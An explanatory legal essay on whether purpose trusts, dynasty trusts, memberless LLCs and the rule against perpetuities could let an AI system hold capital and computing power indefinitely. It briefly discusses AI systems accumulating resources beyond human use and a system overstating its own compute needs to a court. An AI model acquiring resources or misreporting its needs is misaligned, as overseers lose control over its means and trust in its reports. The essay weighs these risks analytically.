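# Perpetual trusts, memberless companies and the rule against perpetuities as a limit on AI resources

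## What an AI system would need in order to hold property

Trust law and company law both let people commit property to a plan that continues after they die. Three of these arrangements bear on artificial intelligence. A purpose trust holds money for a stated task and has no beneficiaries. A dynasty trust holds wealth for successive generations, in some places without end. A zero-member company continues after its last owner has left. Through any of them, an AI system might have capital and computing power at its disposal for centuries, with no human having a claim on either. The best-known legal limit on very long holdings is the rule against perpetuities, which originated in England. It voids a future interest in property if the interest might vest (come to belong unconditionally to an identified person) too long after its creation. Whether the rule would stop or even slow such a holding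 depends on what exactly the AI system owns.

### Legal persons, trusts and companies

A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Every human being is one, and so is every company. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as a bundle of such rights and obligations (quoted in Artificial Lawyer, *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?*, 2025). The bundle can vary. A company, for example, can own a warehouse but cannot marry. Alexander, Simon and Pinard distinguish two traditions in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). The law recognises natural persons because of what they already are, whereas it creates fictional persons, such as companies, and can dissolve them.

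A trust is a relationship between people over some property, and is not usually a legal person. The settlor creates the trust and puts property into it. The trustee deals with outsiders as the property's owner and signs the contracts, but must use the property for someone else, the beneficiary. Crawford's *Less Trust Means More Trusts* describes this as splitting title, the claim to be owner. The trustee has legal title, while the beneficiary has equitable title, a right to the benefit of the property that a court will enforce against the trustee. A purpose trust has no beneficiary, so its founder may need to appoint an enforcer, someone who takes the trustee to court if the money is misused.

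The limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of company that is a legal person and owns property in its own name. Its owners are called members. Its managers, who may be members or outsiders, run it. Most of its internal rules come from its operating agreement, a private document that sets out who makes decisions, who receives the profits and what happens when a member leaves.

### Why an AI system cannot hold title

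Alexander and colleagues concluded from accident law, copyright and AI safety statutes as they stood in 2025 that current law universally treats AI systems as objects, incapable of holding rights or owing duties. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) also starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so the legal problems concern the people and companies who use it. The Commission raised the "perhaps radical" option of granting personality to some systems, but thought it unclear that any existing one was advanced enough, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

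In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a copyright case, Judge Millett (2025) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that "machines do not have property." Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its author. Millett reasoned that a copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under the statute. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 March 2026 (SCOTUSblog, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2026).

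However, the case is weaker authority on property in general than that sentence suggests. The court was interpreting the word "author" in the Copyright Act, and it assumed that machines cannot own property, treating this as one of seven clues to the word's meaning. It also conceded that authors have not always needed the capacity to own property, since married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright while the law forbade them to own the copyrights. Some legislatures have been more direct. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed measures against recognising AI systems as legal persons.

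None of this prevents software from handling money. Bayern remarks in *Autonomous Organizations* that nobody in the United States checks birth certificates when recording a deed, so a robot's attempt to buy a house might go unnoticed. Cryptocurrency does not require a registry of owners. Whoever has the private key, the secret number that authorises payments, can spend the coins, and a program can store a key as easily as a person can. Payment companies are also working to give AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) access to ordinary money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes several products that let agents make purchases on a consumer's behalf.

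This kind of control is fragile because the program does not hold title. It cannot sue a thief who copies the key and empties the wallet, and it has no contract to rely on if a hosting company switches off the server. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that agents without a sponsoring legal entity cannot use traditional financial services or enter binding agreements, and that even an agent behind a shell company or a trust depends on human directors or beneficiaries.

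Legal scholars disagree about whether every chain of ownership must have natural persons at the top. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, holds that the law requires this. Bayern thinks that software can "inhabit" an LLC under existing statutes and so acquire, for practical purposes, what a legal person has. On either view, the AI system does not itself become the company. Alexander and colleagues compare this to rivers that legislatures have made into legal persons, where the legal person is an organisation of humans with duties towards the river, and the river itself remains a thing. Someone who wanted property to serve an AI system would likewise have to build a legal person around it or find a trustee.

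### Ten million dollars and one AI system

Suppose that a founder leaves $10 million to keep one AI system running for ever and names no human beneficiary. Someone could plausibly want to do this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an online community, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members have developed companions through long conversations with a chatbot. For some of them, the withdrawal of an old model can feel like the death of a loved one, which gives them a strong motive to press for guarantees that older models will stay available.

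In the same community, a companion's character depends on a particular language model together with the stored record of its conversations, so "one AI system" has to mean the two together. A newer model given the same record may respond quite differently. The founder therefore has to own and preserve the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the record, and the code that joins the two. If the model belongs to a developer that only sells access to it, she has no weights to leave, and her $10 million can buy access only for as long as the developer is willing to sell it.

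Storing the files is cheap, but running them takes processors. Her trustee or company can buy chips, along with somewhere to put them, electricity and repairs, or it can rent capacity from a cloud provider under a hosting contract. Neither arrangement lasts, because chips fail or become outdated within years, contracts expire, and providers raise prices or close. Nobody can hold computing power for three centuries the way a family can hold a farm. In practice, "holding compute" means having some chips or a hosting contract now, plus the money and legal capacity to keep replacing them.

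Whether an AI system runs on owned or rented machines could also affect who owns the software if records don't show an owner. Fagan proposes applying old rules about found and captured things to AI systems that no one can trace to an owner. If the system is on a server that one person uses exclusively, that person could take it, much as a landowner may claim an animal caught on enclosed land. If it is in a public cloud, it would go to the first party to gain decrypted access. If courts accepted this, a founder who funds a trust to maintain an AI system but doesn't carefully document ownership of its weights may leave the system open to being claimed by someone else.

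### Benefiting, deciding and being maintained

Saying that the AI system "has" the $10 million conflates three positions. The system might be the one the money is meant to benefit. It might decide how to invest and spend the money. Or it might be the thing that the money maintains, as a fund can maintain a tomb. These positions are perhaps easy to confuse because a rich adult who manages her own fortune and lives on it occupies all three, but the law has long had ways to separate them.

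Roman slave owners could grant a slave a *peculium*, a separate fund for doing business on the owner's behalf, as Leibo and colleagues recount. The owner kept the gains even though the slave made the decisions. *Once Removed* (2025), a podcast by the law firm McGuireWoods, discusses a modern counterpart, an AI program trained on a settlor's wishes and built into the trust as a trustee so that it would keep deciding as the settlor would have. The program need not benefit from the trust. Since a trustee ordinarily holds title and the program cannot, a human or corporate trustee would presumably have to hold it and act on the program's output.

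An American cannot leave money to a cat, Bayern notes, but can set up a trust that pays for the cat's care. Unlike a tomb, the cat is better off for the money, but it has no legal right to any of it. Alexander and colleagues observe that the law already distinguishes having a welfare from being a legal person, since statutes protect animals from cruelty while classing them as objects. An AI system might turn out to have a welfare, like the cat, or to have none, like the tomb, but the trust would operate in the same way in either case.

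The founder can make her AI system the thing that the trust maintains. She cannot make it a beneficiary in the strict sense, with a right to sue, because it is not a legal person. She can also try to give it the power to decide, by telling the trustee to follow its instructions or by writing the same requirement into an LLC's operating agreement. The combination deserves more attention than either role alone, because a system that directs the fund that pays for its own servers has most of what an owner has in practice, even though nothing is in its name.

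### What the arrangement has to supply

Whichever form the founder chooses must provide title, decisions, enforcement, duration and growth if it is to last. Title is the simplest, because either a trustee or a company can own the chips, the weights and the investments and sign the hosting contract.

Someone or something must then decide when to replace the hardware, which provider to use and which shares to sell. Bayern regards a trust deed or an operating agreement as already a kind of algorithm that people carry out under court supervision, so handing some of the steps to software is a smaller change than it looks. Even unintelligent software would do, as long as it has a physical state that others can verify. Events that the drafter did not foresee are harder to handle. Fagan gives the example of a manager ordered to buy materials at a set price, who misses the saving when the market falls.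 He thinks no corporation has yet done away with managerial discretion because business is unpredictable. Many such surprises would arise under instructions meant to run for centuries. A capable AI system with real discretion would cope with them better than a fixed rule, but it would also be harder to hold to the founder's plan.

An arrangement with no human beneficiary is weakest on enforcement. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) argues that the traditional beneficiary requirement ensured that someone with a legal claim could watch the trustee, and did not express a unified theory of human flourishing. Without that person, a trustee could overpay himself from the $10 million for decades. Even if the AI system detected the missing money, it could not file a claim. Crawford still thinks that American law most likely permits trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions.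 If so, finding someone to watch the trustee is a practical problem for the founder, not a reason for a court to refuse her at the outset.

Practical and legal limits both affect how long a trust or company can hold property. Trustees die and need successors. A company can continue indefinitely, but a state can dissolve one that stops filing its reports and paying its fees. Legal rules also cap how long certain interests in property, or certain kinds of trust, may last.

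Without growth, costs eventually exhaust the fund. If the $10 million earns an illustrative 4 per cent a year above inflation, the trustee can spend $400,000 a year indefinitely without shrinking the capital. If the system costs $250,000 a year to run, the other $150,000 is added to the capital and earns a return too, which lawyers call accumulation. The system may also earn money. Fagan describes software that takes payment for its work, covers its own server charges and invests in new capabilities. The software would not legally own these earnings. He argues that they should go to its creator, where the creator is traceable, because people will build less if they cannot keep the proceeds. In the founder's case, a well-drafted transfer would direct the earnings to the trustee or company that now owns the system, and the fund could then grow well beyond what she put in.

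### Resources out of reach, or a system without means

*Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) imagines a man who entrusts his intellectual property, or a nonprofit he founded, to a superintelligent partner. It then asks whether such systems could together hold enough to move markets, affect politics or "withhold resources from human use". It warns that managing someone else's property can quickly become holding property of one's own. A single fund of $10 million is too small to have these effects. That would take either a great many such funds or a few that compound for a very long time. A fund with no human beneficiaries, whose only regular expense is its server bill, can compound more easily because no heirs spend its money or fight over it in court. The chips and electricity it buys are not available to anyone else.

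Bayern does not share fears of this sort. He writes that if a malicious AI conquers the world, it is unlikely to do so by buying houses. This seems a fair answer to the fear of conquest, but it does not address a slower possibility that requires no malice. If an honest trustee and every successor followed the founder's instructions exactly, the money and everything it bought would stay out of human hands permanently.

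The opposing concern is that an AI system with interests of its own but no secure resources would exist only as long as some customer or developer kept paying for it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a "digital elder" that has kept a community's language and history for generations, and suggest that the community's members might feel obliged to protect it from arbitrary deletion whether or not they believed it could feel pain. Nobody has established that any present system has interests that could justify a claim to resources. If a later system did, a law that ended every fund supporting such a system after a century would return the money to human use, but it would also set the date on which the system lost the money that kept it running.

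## What the rule against perpetuities forbids

The rule against perpetuities voids only future interests that might vest too late. It does not limit how long a fund can last, so a charity can hold a house for 300 years without breaking the rule. But a gift of the same house to somebody's grandchildren can be void on the day the will takes effect, because of something that might happen decades later.

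### Gray's sentence, term by term

John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor, gave the rule its standard form in a treatise first published in 1886: "No interest is good unless it must vest, if at all ..." A "life in being" is someone already alive when the interest is created. In *Perpetuities Literacy for the 21st Century*, Lynn says that both students and practising lawyers find Gray's sentence elliptical, and explains it phrase by phrase.

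An interest is a right in property. The rule applies to future interests that depend on something uncertain, such as a gift to a grandchild who may never be born. American law exempts rights that the giver keeps for herself. If she gives land to a school and keeps the right to have it back when the school closes, the rule does not apply to that right, however long the school stays open.

"Good" means valid at the moment of creation, so a gift that breaks the traditional rule is void from the start. A gift in a will is created when the person who made the will dies, and a gift in a trust when the settlor can no longer revoke the trust.

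According to the Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Rule Against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000), an interest vests when the recipient is identifiable, no condition on the gift remains to be met, and, in a gift to a group, the size of each share is fixed. An interest can vest long before its holder takes possession. If a will leaves a farm to Ben for life and then to his sister Ruth, Ruth's interest vests at once, although she may wait fifty years to move in.

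The words "if at all" allow for gifts that fail. A gift to a ten-year-old "if she reaches 21" is valid, even though she may die at 15 and take nothing, because whether she reaches 21 will be settled within her lifetime. The rule requires only that the gift be certain to either vest or fail in time.

The deadline is 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the interest was created, with an allowance for any pregnancy then under way. That person is called the measuring life. Twenty-one was the age of majority, so a landowner could tie up property through his son's lifetime and until his grandchildren came of age.

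None of these terms limits how long anyone may hold property. Lynn gives the example of a trust that pays income to B for life, then to B's children for their lives, and then distributes the capital to B's grandchildren. If B is alive when the trust begins, the gift to the grandchildren is void. The trust can still outlast the perpetuity period, because a child born to B later may receive income into old age. Teaching material from Oxford University Press describes a charitable trust that could run for centuries, with the property going to the grantor's heirs if the charity ever fails. The rule voids the gift to the heirs because they might be born hundreds of years later, but the charity can still hold the property indefinitely.

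The rule against perpetuities is quite different from a true limit on duration, such as one the Law Reform Commission quotes from its counterpart in the Canadian province of Manitoba. Under that limit, no trust may last more than 100 years, and whoever is in possession of the property at that point becomes its outright owner.

### A gift that is good and a gift that is void

Suppose Ann dies in 2026. Her will leaves a farm to her son Ben for life, and then to any of his children who reach 21. Ben is alive and has one daughter, Clara, who is three.

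To test the children's gift, a lawyer looks for someone alive at Ann's death whose life guarantees that it will be settled in time whether each child qualifies. Ben meets this test because he can have no more children after he dies, apart from one already conceived. Within 21 years of his death, allowing for a pregnancy, each of his children will have either reached 21 or died younger. The gift is therefore valid, whatever happens to the family afterwards.

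If the children must instead reach 25, neither Ben's life nor Clara's guarantees any longer that the gift will vest or fail in time. Ben could have a son, Dan, in 2030. Ben and Clara could both die in 2031, which would put the deadline in 2052. Dan would not reach 25 until 2055, three years too late. Because this could happen, the gift to the children is void in 2026, before Dan would be born.

Clara loses her share too. Whether she reaches 25 will be settled within her own lifetime, so a gift to her alone would have been valid. But courts treat a gift to a group as a unit, so if it is void for one possible member, it is void for all. Ben keeps his life interest.

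The result would also change if Ben had died before Ann. All his children would then be alive or conceived at her death, and each could serve as his or her own measuring life, so the gift would be valid even with the age set at 25. Lynn, who works through gifts at both ages, recommends answering any question about whether such a gift is valid by asking what the relevant facts are.

### Judging by what might happen

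Ann's second gift fails because of a birth and two early deaths that will probably never occur, and real gifts have failed because of stranger possibilities. In *Jee v. Audley* (1787), a testator left money to Mary Hall and, if her line of descendants ever ran out, to whichever daughters of John and Elizabeth Jee were then living. The Jees were old, but the court presumed that people of any age can have children. A daughter born after the testator's death might therefore receive the money long after everyone alive at his death had died. Because a gift to a group is void for every member if it is void for any of them, the existing daughters got nothing.

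In *Re Wood* (1894), a testator left property to whichever of his descendants were alive when his gravel pits ran out. Only half an acre of the original six remained to be dug, but the court voided the gift because the digging might have taken more than 21 years. The Law Reform Commission recounts that the pits in fact ran out six years after his death, before the case came to court.

The lawyers who developed the rule ignored what actually happened later because they thought it essential to know what a will did as soon as it took effect. An executor has to know who owns what, and so does anyone thinking of buying the land or lending against it. If the validity of Ann's gift depended on later events, her family might have to wait until the 2050s to find out who owned the farm.

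Irish courts tried to soften the test without giving up this certainty. In *Exham v. Beamish* (1939), Judge Gavan Duffy would hear medical evidence that a couple could have had no more children when they made their settlement, but he refused to consider whether they had any afterwards. It is hard to justify admitting the first kind of evidence and excluding the second, and the commission doubted that this position could last, especially as fertility treatment makes more births possible.

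### The Duke of Norfolk's Case

The rule came out of a long contest between landowners, who wanted to keep estates in the family, and courts, which favoured free sale of land. Cronan, in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, begins the history in 1285, when an English statute allowed the fee tail, a form of ownership that passed down the family line and that no holder could sell. Judges later let holders escape this restriction by deliberately losing a staged lawsuit, which left them with land they could sell. Landowners' lawyers then turned to chains of conditional future gifts, some of which the courts' older rules did not cover.

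In the Duke of Norfolk's Case, which came before Lord Nottingham in the early 1680s, a trust gave a 200-year term in some property to a second son, Henry, and his male heirs. If the eldest son, Thomas, died without male issue during Henry's lifetime, the property would shift to a third son, Charles. Nottingham upheld the gift to Charles because the shift would happen while Henry was alive or not at all. The gift's validity depended on how long it might take to learn whether Charles would get the property, not on the length of the term.

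Later judges lengthened the period. In *Thellusson v. Woodford* (1805) they allowed a donor to choose measuring lives with no connection to the gift, and in *Cadell v. Palmer* they accepted the additional 21 years. *The Death of the Rule Against Perpetuities* (Dobris, 2000) describes the outcome as a compromise between rich people who wanted to tie up their property forever and heirs who wanted it outright and immediately.

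### The reasons for the rule, and how well they have lasted

The original justification for the rule was commercial. When agriculture was the only major industry, land that no living person could sell held back the whole economy. The Law Reform Commission thought this argument had lost most of its force by 2000, because trustees can almost always sell the land, and the future interests then attach to the proceeds. A modern version of the argument is that trustees invest too cautiously, which deprives the economy of risk capital. The commission replied that the sums must be very small relative to the economy. That seems a fair answer for Irish family trusts, but it would be weaker for funds that pay nobody and keep growing.

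Others defend the rule as fair between generations. Lewis Simes, an American property scholar whom the commission quotes, thought it balanced the wishes of today's owners against the similar wishes of those who come after them. The commission found it odd to insist on fairness only here, when for centuries the law had generally let people make wills as imprudent or ungrateful as they liked. It also observed that when a gift fails, the property usually goes to someone the testator knew and had decided not to benefit.

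The commission gave the most weight to the argument about the "dead hand", the control that people exercise over property after their deaths. The dead cannot respond to a new tax, a grandchild's illness or the collapse of the family business. But the rule deals poorly with this problem, because it voids remote gifts that still make sense and allows foolish trusts whose interests all vest early. The commission preferred to let courts vary trusts as circumstances change, and it recommended abolishing the rule. The Irish parliament abolished it in 2009.

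Under *Saunders v. Vautier*, a nineteenth-century English case, the beneficiaries of a trust can end it and take the property if they are all adults of sound mind and all agree. A fund that exists only to run an AI system has no beneficiaries who could agree to this. The dead-hand argument therefore applies more strongly to such a fund than to the family trusts the commission had in mind, even if the rule against perpetuities is the wrong way to act on it.

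### Whose life counts

The terms of a gift can imply a measuring life. In a gift to the children of Ann's son, the son is a measuring life even if the will doesn't mention him, because his life limits when his children can be born. In a gift to "such of my grandchildren as reach 21", the testator's children are the measuring lives, although they receive nothing.

A will can also name people who have nothing to do with the gift. English and Irish lawyers have long used a "royal lives" clause, which measures the period by the lives of a named British monarch's descendants who are alive when the gift takes effect. Reference books record their births and deaths, so the end of the period is easy to prove. Some Irish drafters have instead used the family of Éamon de Valera, the former president. If the youngest person in the group is a newborn who lives to 95, the period lasts 116 years.

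The group of measuring lives cannot be too large. New York's statute, as published by the New York State Senate, does not allow so many that it would be unreasonably difficult to prove when they ended.

The lives must also be human. In *In re Kelly* (1932), an Irish case about money for the upkeep of a man's greyhounds, Judge Meredith held that "lives" means human lives and declined to work out how long a dog might live. Morris and Leach, whose English treatise the Law Reform Commission quotes, exclude companies as well as animals. An AI system would presumably be excluded too, so a founder could not extend the period by tying it to the lifespan of software that may never stop. Legal personality would not obviously change this, because a company is a legal person and still cannot be a measuring life.

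When no human life is relevant, the period is 21 years. A gift to "such of my descendants as are alive twenty years after my death" falls within that period, but the gift in the gravel pits example did not. Suppose the founder with $10 million directs that, when her AI system shuts down, the remaining money goes to her descendants then living. Under the traditional rule that gift is void, because the system might run for more than 21 years and no human lifetime limits when it will shut down. The trustee's spending on the system in the meantime is not a future gift to anyone, so its validity depends on other law.

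### Waiting to see, 90 years and 125 years

Most reformers kept a deadline but stopped voiding gifts merely because they might vest too late. Under a wait-and-see statute, a gift stands until it becomes clear that it cannot vest in time. Pennsylvania passed the first such statute in the 1940s. England followed with the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 1964, and New Zealand, Northern Ireland and several Australian and Canadian jurisdictions made similar changes.

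Wait-and-see would have saved the gift in *Re Wood*, because the gravel ran out after six years. It would probably save Ann's second gift too. If Dan is at least four when his father dies, he will reach 25 within the following 21 years.

Waiting leaves ownership uncertain for longer. It also requires a court to know exactly whose deaths end the wait, whereas under the old test a lawyer only had to find one life that proved the gift valid. American scholars argued for years over whose deaths should count, a question that using a fixed number of years avoids.

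The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities uses a period of 90 years. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states to adopt, approved it in 1986 under an earlier name. As Lynn explains, an interest is valid if it either satisfies Gray's test at the outset or actually vests or terminates within 90 years of its creation. If a gift fails both tests, a court can rewrite it to fit the period, a power lawyers call *cy pres*.

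England's 1964 Act let a settlor choose any period up to 80 years, according to a supplement from Oxford University Press. If the settlor chose none, the period was still based on lives in being. The Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 then set a single period of 125 years for new trusts, regardless of the trust deed, and kept the wait-and-see rule. If the founder's trust began in 2026, the gift to her descendants would be valid in a state with the uniform rule if the system shut down by 2116, and in England if it shut down by 2151.

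These periods are far from universal. New York still uses words close to Gray's own, but by Cronan's account nearly two-thirds of American jurisdictions had modified, limited or repealed the rule by the end of the twentieth century.

### Three limits that share a name

Lawyers often use "the rule against perpetuities" to mean several different rules. An older law review article, *Modern Rule Against Perpetuities*, distinguishes four. Three limits matter for a fund that supports an AI system, and the founder's trust could violate each of them separately.

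Gray's rule limits how late an interest can vest. It voids a gift to descendants who may not be born until long after the trust begins, but it does not apply to the years in which the trustee holds the money and pays the server bills.

Whether the trustee may keep paying those bills for centuries depends on how long the law lets a purpose trust last. Courts have traditionally limited a trust with no beneficiary to lives in being plus 21 years, the same period used in the rule against perpetuities. The shared period explains much of the confusion between the two limits, but a statute can change one without changing the other. The English Act of 2009 gave future interests 125 years and left the limit on purpose trusts as it was.

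Other rules restrict how long a trustee may accumulate income, and they can apply even when nobody's ownership is in doubt. If a trust gives its entire capital to Clara, who is alive and has no conditions to meet, her interest vests at once and satisfies Gray's rule. An instruction to reinvest all the income for 80 years before paying her estate would still be an accumulation.

If the founder leaves out the gift to her descendants and names nobody to take what remains, Gray's rule has nothing to void, because no gift could vest too late. Only the limits on purpose trusts and on accumulation could then restrict the fund.

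## Purpose trusts, which hold property for a task

The founder with $10 million avoids Gray's rule by naming nobody to take what remains, but English and American judges long held that a private trust must have a beneficiary, and an AI system cannot be one. Under that requirement, a trust to keep the system running would usually fail on the first day, and the money would go to the founder's family. Many legislatures have since passed statutes allowing such trusts. The statutes differ on how long a trust may last and whether a court can take away money the purpose does not need.

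### The beneficiary principle

The rule that a private trust must have a beneficiary comes from *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), an English case in which a will left property to the bishop to spend on "benevolence and liberality". The court held the gift void. A generous act need not be charitable in the legal sense, so this was not a charitable trust, and no particular person had a right to the money. Brown and Iwobi, in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, quote the judge's requirement that there be "somebody in whose favour the court can decree performance". On appeal in 1805, the court added that it must be able to review how a trustee runs a trust and remedy any mismanagement. When a trust fails this test, the property returns to the giver's estate under a resulting trust.

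Charitable trusts have no beneficiaries in this sense either, but the Attorney General can sue on the public's behalf if the trustees misuse the money. The founder's trust might count as charitable if she opened her AI system to researchers, but a trust to keep one person's chatbot companion running almost certainly would not.

Courts have used the principle to strike down trusts for harmless purposes as well as vague ones. The playwright George Bernard Shaw left money to establish a 40-letter alphabet. In 1957 a court held that the gift failed because it was neither charitable nor for identifiable people.

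### Graves, horses and hounds

English judges made a few exceptions, for the care of animals, the upkeep of graves and monuments, and the saying of private masses. In *Re Dean* (1889), a judge upheld an annuity to maintain a dead man's horses and hounds for fifty years. Lawyers call these arrangements trusts of imperfect obligation, because the trustee may carry out the purpose but nobody can force him to. In *Re Endacott* (1960), Lord Justice Harman called the exceptions "troublesome and anomalous", and the Court of Appeal refused to add to them. An English court would be unlikely to add one for AI systems now.

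Even a trust on the list is subject to the traditional limit on purpose trusts, usually 21 years. Drafters can comply by wording the trust to last only as long as the law allows. In 1932 a court accepted a trust that was to continue only "so far as the trustees could legally do so".

Gary's *The Oregon Stewardship Trust* describes how American courts reached a similar position by another route. Many courts let the person who received the money carry out the purpose if he was willing, and called the result an honorary trust. If he didn't carry it out, the heirs could reclaim the property. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American law, would normally end such an arrangement after 21 years. It makes exceptions for a trust that lasts for an animal's life and for one that tends a grave while the settlor's spouse and children are alive. The drafters justified these exceptions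 partly by the modest sums involved, a justification that would not cover a $10 million fund for computing.

Rounds shows in *Trusts for pets* that a careful lawyer can provide for an animal without any exception or special statute. The pet's owner makes a human caregiver the beneficiary of an annuity that lasts only while she has custody of the pet and treats it properly. The founder could likewise give an annuity to a technician for as long as the technician keeps the AI system running. The technician would be a true beneficiary with a right to sue, so the trust would satisfy *Morice*. But she would have much less reason to protect the rest of the fund than to protect her own annuity. When she retired, the annuity would have to pass to a successor whom nobody can identify today, and Gray's rule could void that successor's interest.

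### Statutes that supply an enforcer

Legislatures dealt with the problem more directly by allowing someone other than a beneficiary to enforce the trust. The most widely copied American provisions are in the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that each state can adopt and alter. Section 408 covers trusts for animals, and Section 409 covers trusts for any other valid non-charitable purpose. The founder of a trust for an AI system would have to use Section 409.

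The table sets out the American statutes as Gary described them in 2019 and the Cayman and Scottish ones as Brown and Iwobi described them in 2025.

| Statute | Who enforces | How long the trust may last | Whether a court may remove excess money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 408 (animals) | A person whom the settlor names, or one whom the court appoints | Until the last of the animals dies | Yes |
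| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 (other purposes) | The same | 21 years, unless the state chooses another period | Yes |
| Delaware, section 3556 | The same | No limit | No such clause |
| Cayman Islands, STAR trusts | An enforcer | No limit | No such power reported |
| Scotland, Act of 2024 | A supervisor, or anyone with an interest in the purpose | No limit | Not simply for excess, but it may redirect money if the purpose fails or circumstances change |

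The Uniform Trust Code's provisions on honorary trusts were written mostly for graves, pets and small benevolent gifts. They were meant to make these trusts enforceable, and they kept the old time limit. Section 409 puts the figure of 21 years in brackets to show that a state could substitute its own. Oregon chose 90 years, which matches the period in the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities.

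Delaware kept the enforcer but removed both restrictions. Under section 3556, a purpose trust is valid as long as its purpose is "not impossible of attainment", and it can last indefinitely. But a Delaware trust that owns land directly must distribute it within 110 years of acquiring it. The trust can avoid this limit by owning shares in a company that owns the land, so a founder could still have her own building for the servers.

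South Dakota has gone further in some respects. Its statute expressly excludes any common law rule that limits the duration of a purpose trust. The trustee need not file reports or accounts unless a court orders it. This suits a founder who values privacy, but if the enforcer neglects the trust, there may be no record for anyone else to check.

The Cayman Islands, a British territory with a large trust industry, created the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime), or STAR, in 1997. It gives an enforcer the right to sue and exempts the trust from the perpetuity period. Scottish reformers used it as a model for the Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024, though they preferred the word "supervisor" to "enforcer".

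A Scottish supervisor has the rights that a beneficiary would have had, including to inspect and copy the trust's documents and to take the trustee to court. The supervisor cannot also be the trustee, and a court can appoint a supervisor in certain circumstances. Scots law never had a rule against perpetuities, and the Act also removed Scotland's separate restrictions on accumulation and on successive life interests. A court can redirect all or part of the property if carrying out the purpose becomes impossible, unlawful or inappropriate in changed circumstances. A court cannot use this power merely because a fund is too large, but if a fund for one AI system grew to a thousand times its original size, somebody could at least argue that the circumstances had changed.

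Alexandra Braun, whose criticism Brown and Iwobi discuss, warned that these provisions would create a "beneficial vacuum". The settlor's and trustee's creditors could not reach the property, and there would be no beneficiaries whose creditors could. Brown and Iwobi think the court's power to redirect property partly answers her criticism. They are less sure about supervision. The Act makes supervisors fiduciaries, people with a legal duty of loyalty, but it is unclear to whom they owe that duty when a trust has no beneficiaries. The Act also sets no penalty for a supervisor who does nothing.

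An enforcer is a weaker check on the trustee because, unlike a beneficiary, he loses nothing if the trustee steals. He watches the trustee because somebody appointed him, perhaps for a fee. An individual enforcer will also die long before a perpetual trust ends. The founder can provide for successors or appoint a company, but either solution adds more people whom nobody with a stake in the fund is watching. The trust deed could require the trustee to show the accounts to the AI system, but a legal person would still have to decide to sue.

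### Helmsley's dog and "the amount required"

Under sections 408 and 409, a court can remove the excess from a trust if the value of its property "exceeds the amount required for the intended use". Unless the trust deed provides otherwise, the excess goes back to the settlor or to whoever inherits from her. This power grew out of an older rule against capricious purposes. Judges sometimes refused to enforce a trust because the sum was absurdly large for the task, and the power to reduce the sum let them save the trust.

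The famous example is a dog called Trouble. Leona Helmsley, a New York hotel owner, left $12 million in trust for its care. In 2008 a court reduced the trust to $2 million, and the difference went to the charitable trust that was to receive the rest of her estate. (Gary gives the starting figure as $10 million, which is the amount usually reported as removed.)

A court can do this calculation for a dog because a dog's needs have a natural limit. It can eat only so much, and it will die within about fifteen years. An AI system's needs have no such limit, because more processors would let it answer faster, reason for longer about each answer, or run in a thousand copies at once. None of this would be waste in the way that spending beyond a dog's needs would be. The amount required therefore depends almost entirely on how the trust deed describes the use.

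Suppose the deed tells the trustee to keep the system running as it ran on the day the founder died, and that this costs $250,000 a year. A court could then estimate how large a fund the trust needs from how long it may last and what its investments earn after inflation. These figures assume one payment at the end of each year and a constant return.

| How long the trust may last | Fund needed at a 4 per cent return | Fund needed at a 2 per cent return |
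|---|---|---|
| 21 years | $3.5 million | $4.3 million |
| 90 years | $6.1 million | $10.4 million |
| No limit | $6.25 million | $12.5 million |

At a 4 per cent return, a court in a 21-year state could remove $6.5 million of the founder's $10 million, and a court in a 90-year state could remove $3.9 million. At 2 per cent, the court in the 90-year state could remove nothing, so a disagreement between two financial experts about future returns could decide whether the clause has any effect. At 4 per cent, running the system forever takes less than $200,000 more than running it for 90 years, because money needed that far ahead has so long to grow. Once a state allows a long trust, removing the time limit therefore barely changes the amount that a court should leave in it.

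The price of computing may again change how much money the trust needs. If the price fell by half, the same service would need half the fund, and someone could presumably ask a court to review the trust again. If the supplier of an obsolete chip raised its prices, the trustee would have a reason to keep a reserve.

A founder who disliked the clause could describe the purpose more ambitiously, for instance as letting the system develop as far as it can, so that no sum is obviously too large. Gary notes that people who run a business inside a purpose trust could argue that the business needs every dollar. The trustee of an AI system could make the same argument and would be even harder to contradict, because the best evidence of how much computing the system could use might come from the system itself, whose budget is in dispute. A court would probably have to rely on the older doctrines. It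 might hold that the purpose is too indefinite for anyone to tell which spending serves it, or that the amount is unreasonably large whatever the deed says.

A court does none of this unless someone applies. In Helmsley's case, a charity stood to receive the excess. If the founder's deed instead sent the excess to a second trust with a similar purpose, the people who would otherwise have the best reason to apply would gain nothing by doing so.

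### Crawford's case for AI companion trusts

Crawford writes in the abstract of her June 2026 article that trusts for the perpetual maintenance of AI companions are most likely valid, and she places them alongside trusts for animals and for cryopreserved remains. She argues that the beneficiary principle exists to ensure that someone can enforce a trust. If so, a statute that provides an enforcer serves the same purpose, and it makes little difference whether the trust is for an animal or an AI companion.

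The wording of the statutes supports her. Section 409 does not limit trusts to a list of purposes. Delaware requires little more than that the purpose be possible, and keeping a program running plainly is. The word "perpetual" is harder to justify across the United States, because in a state that kept the 21-year period, a trust for an AI companion may be valid but ends after 21 years.

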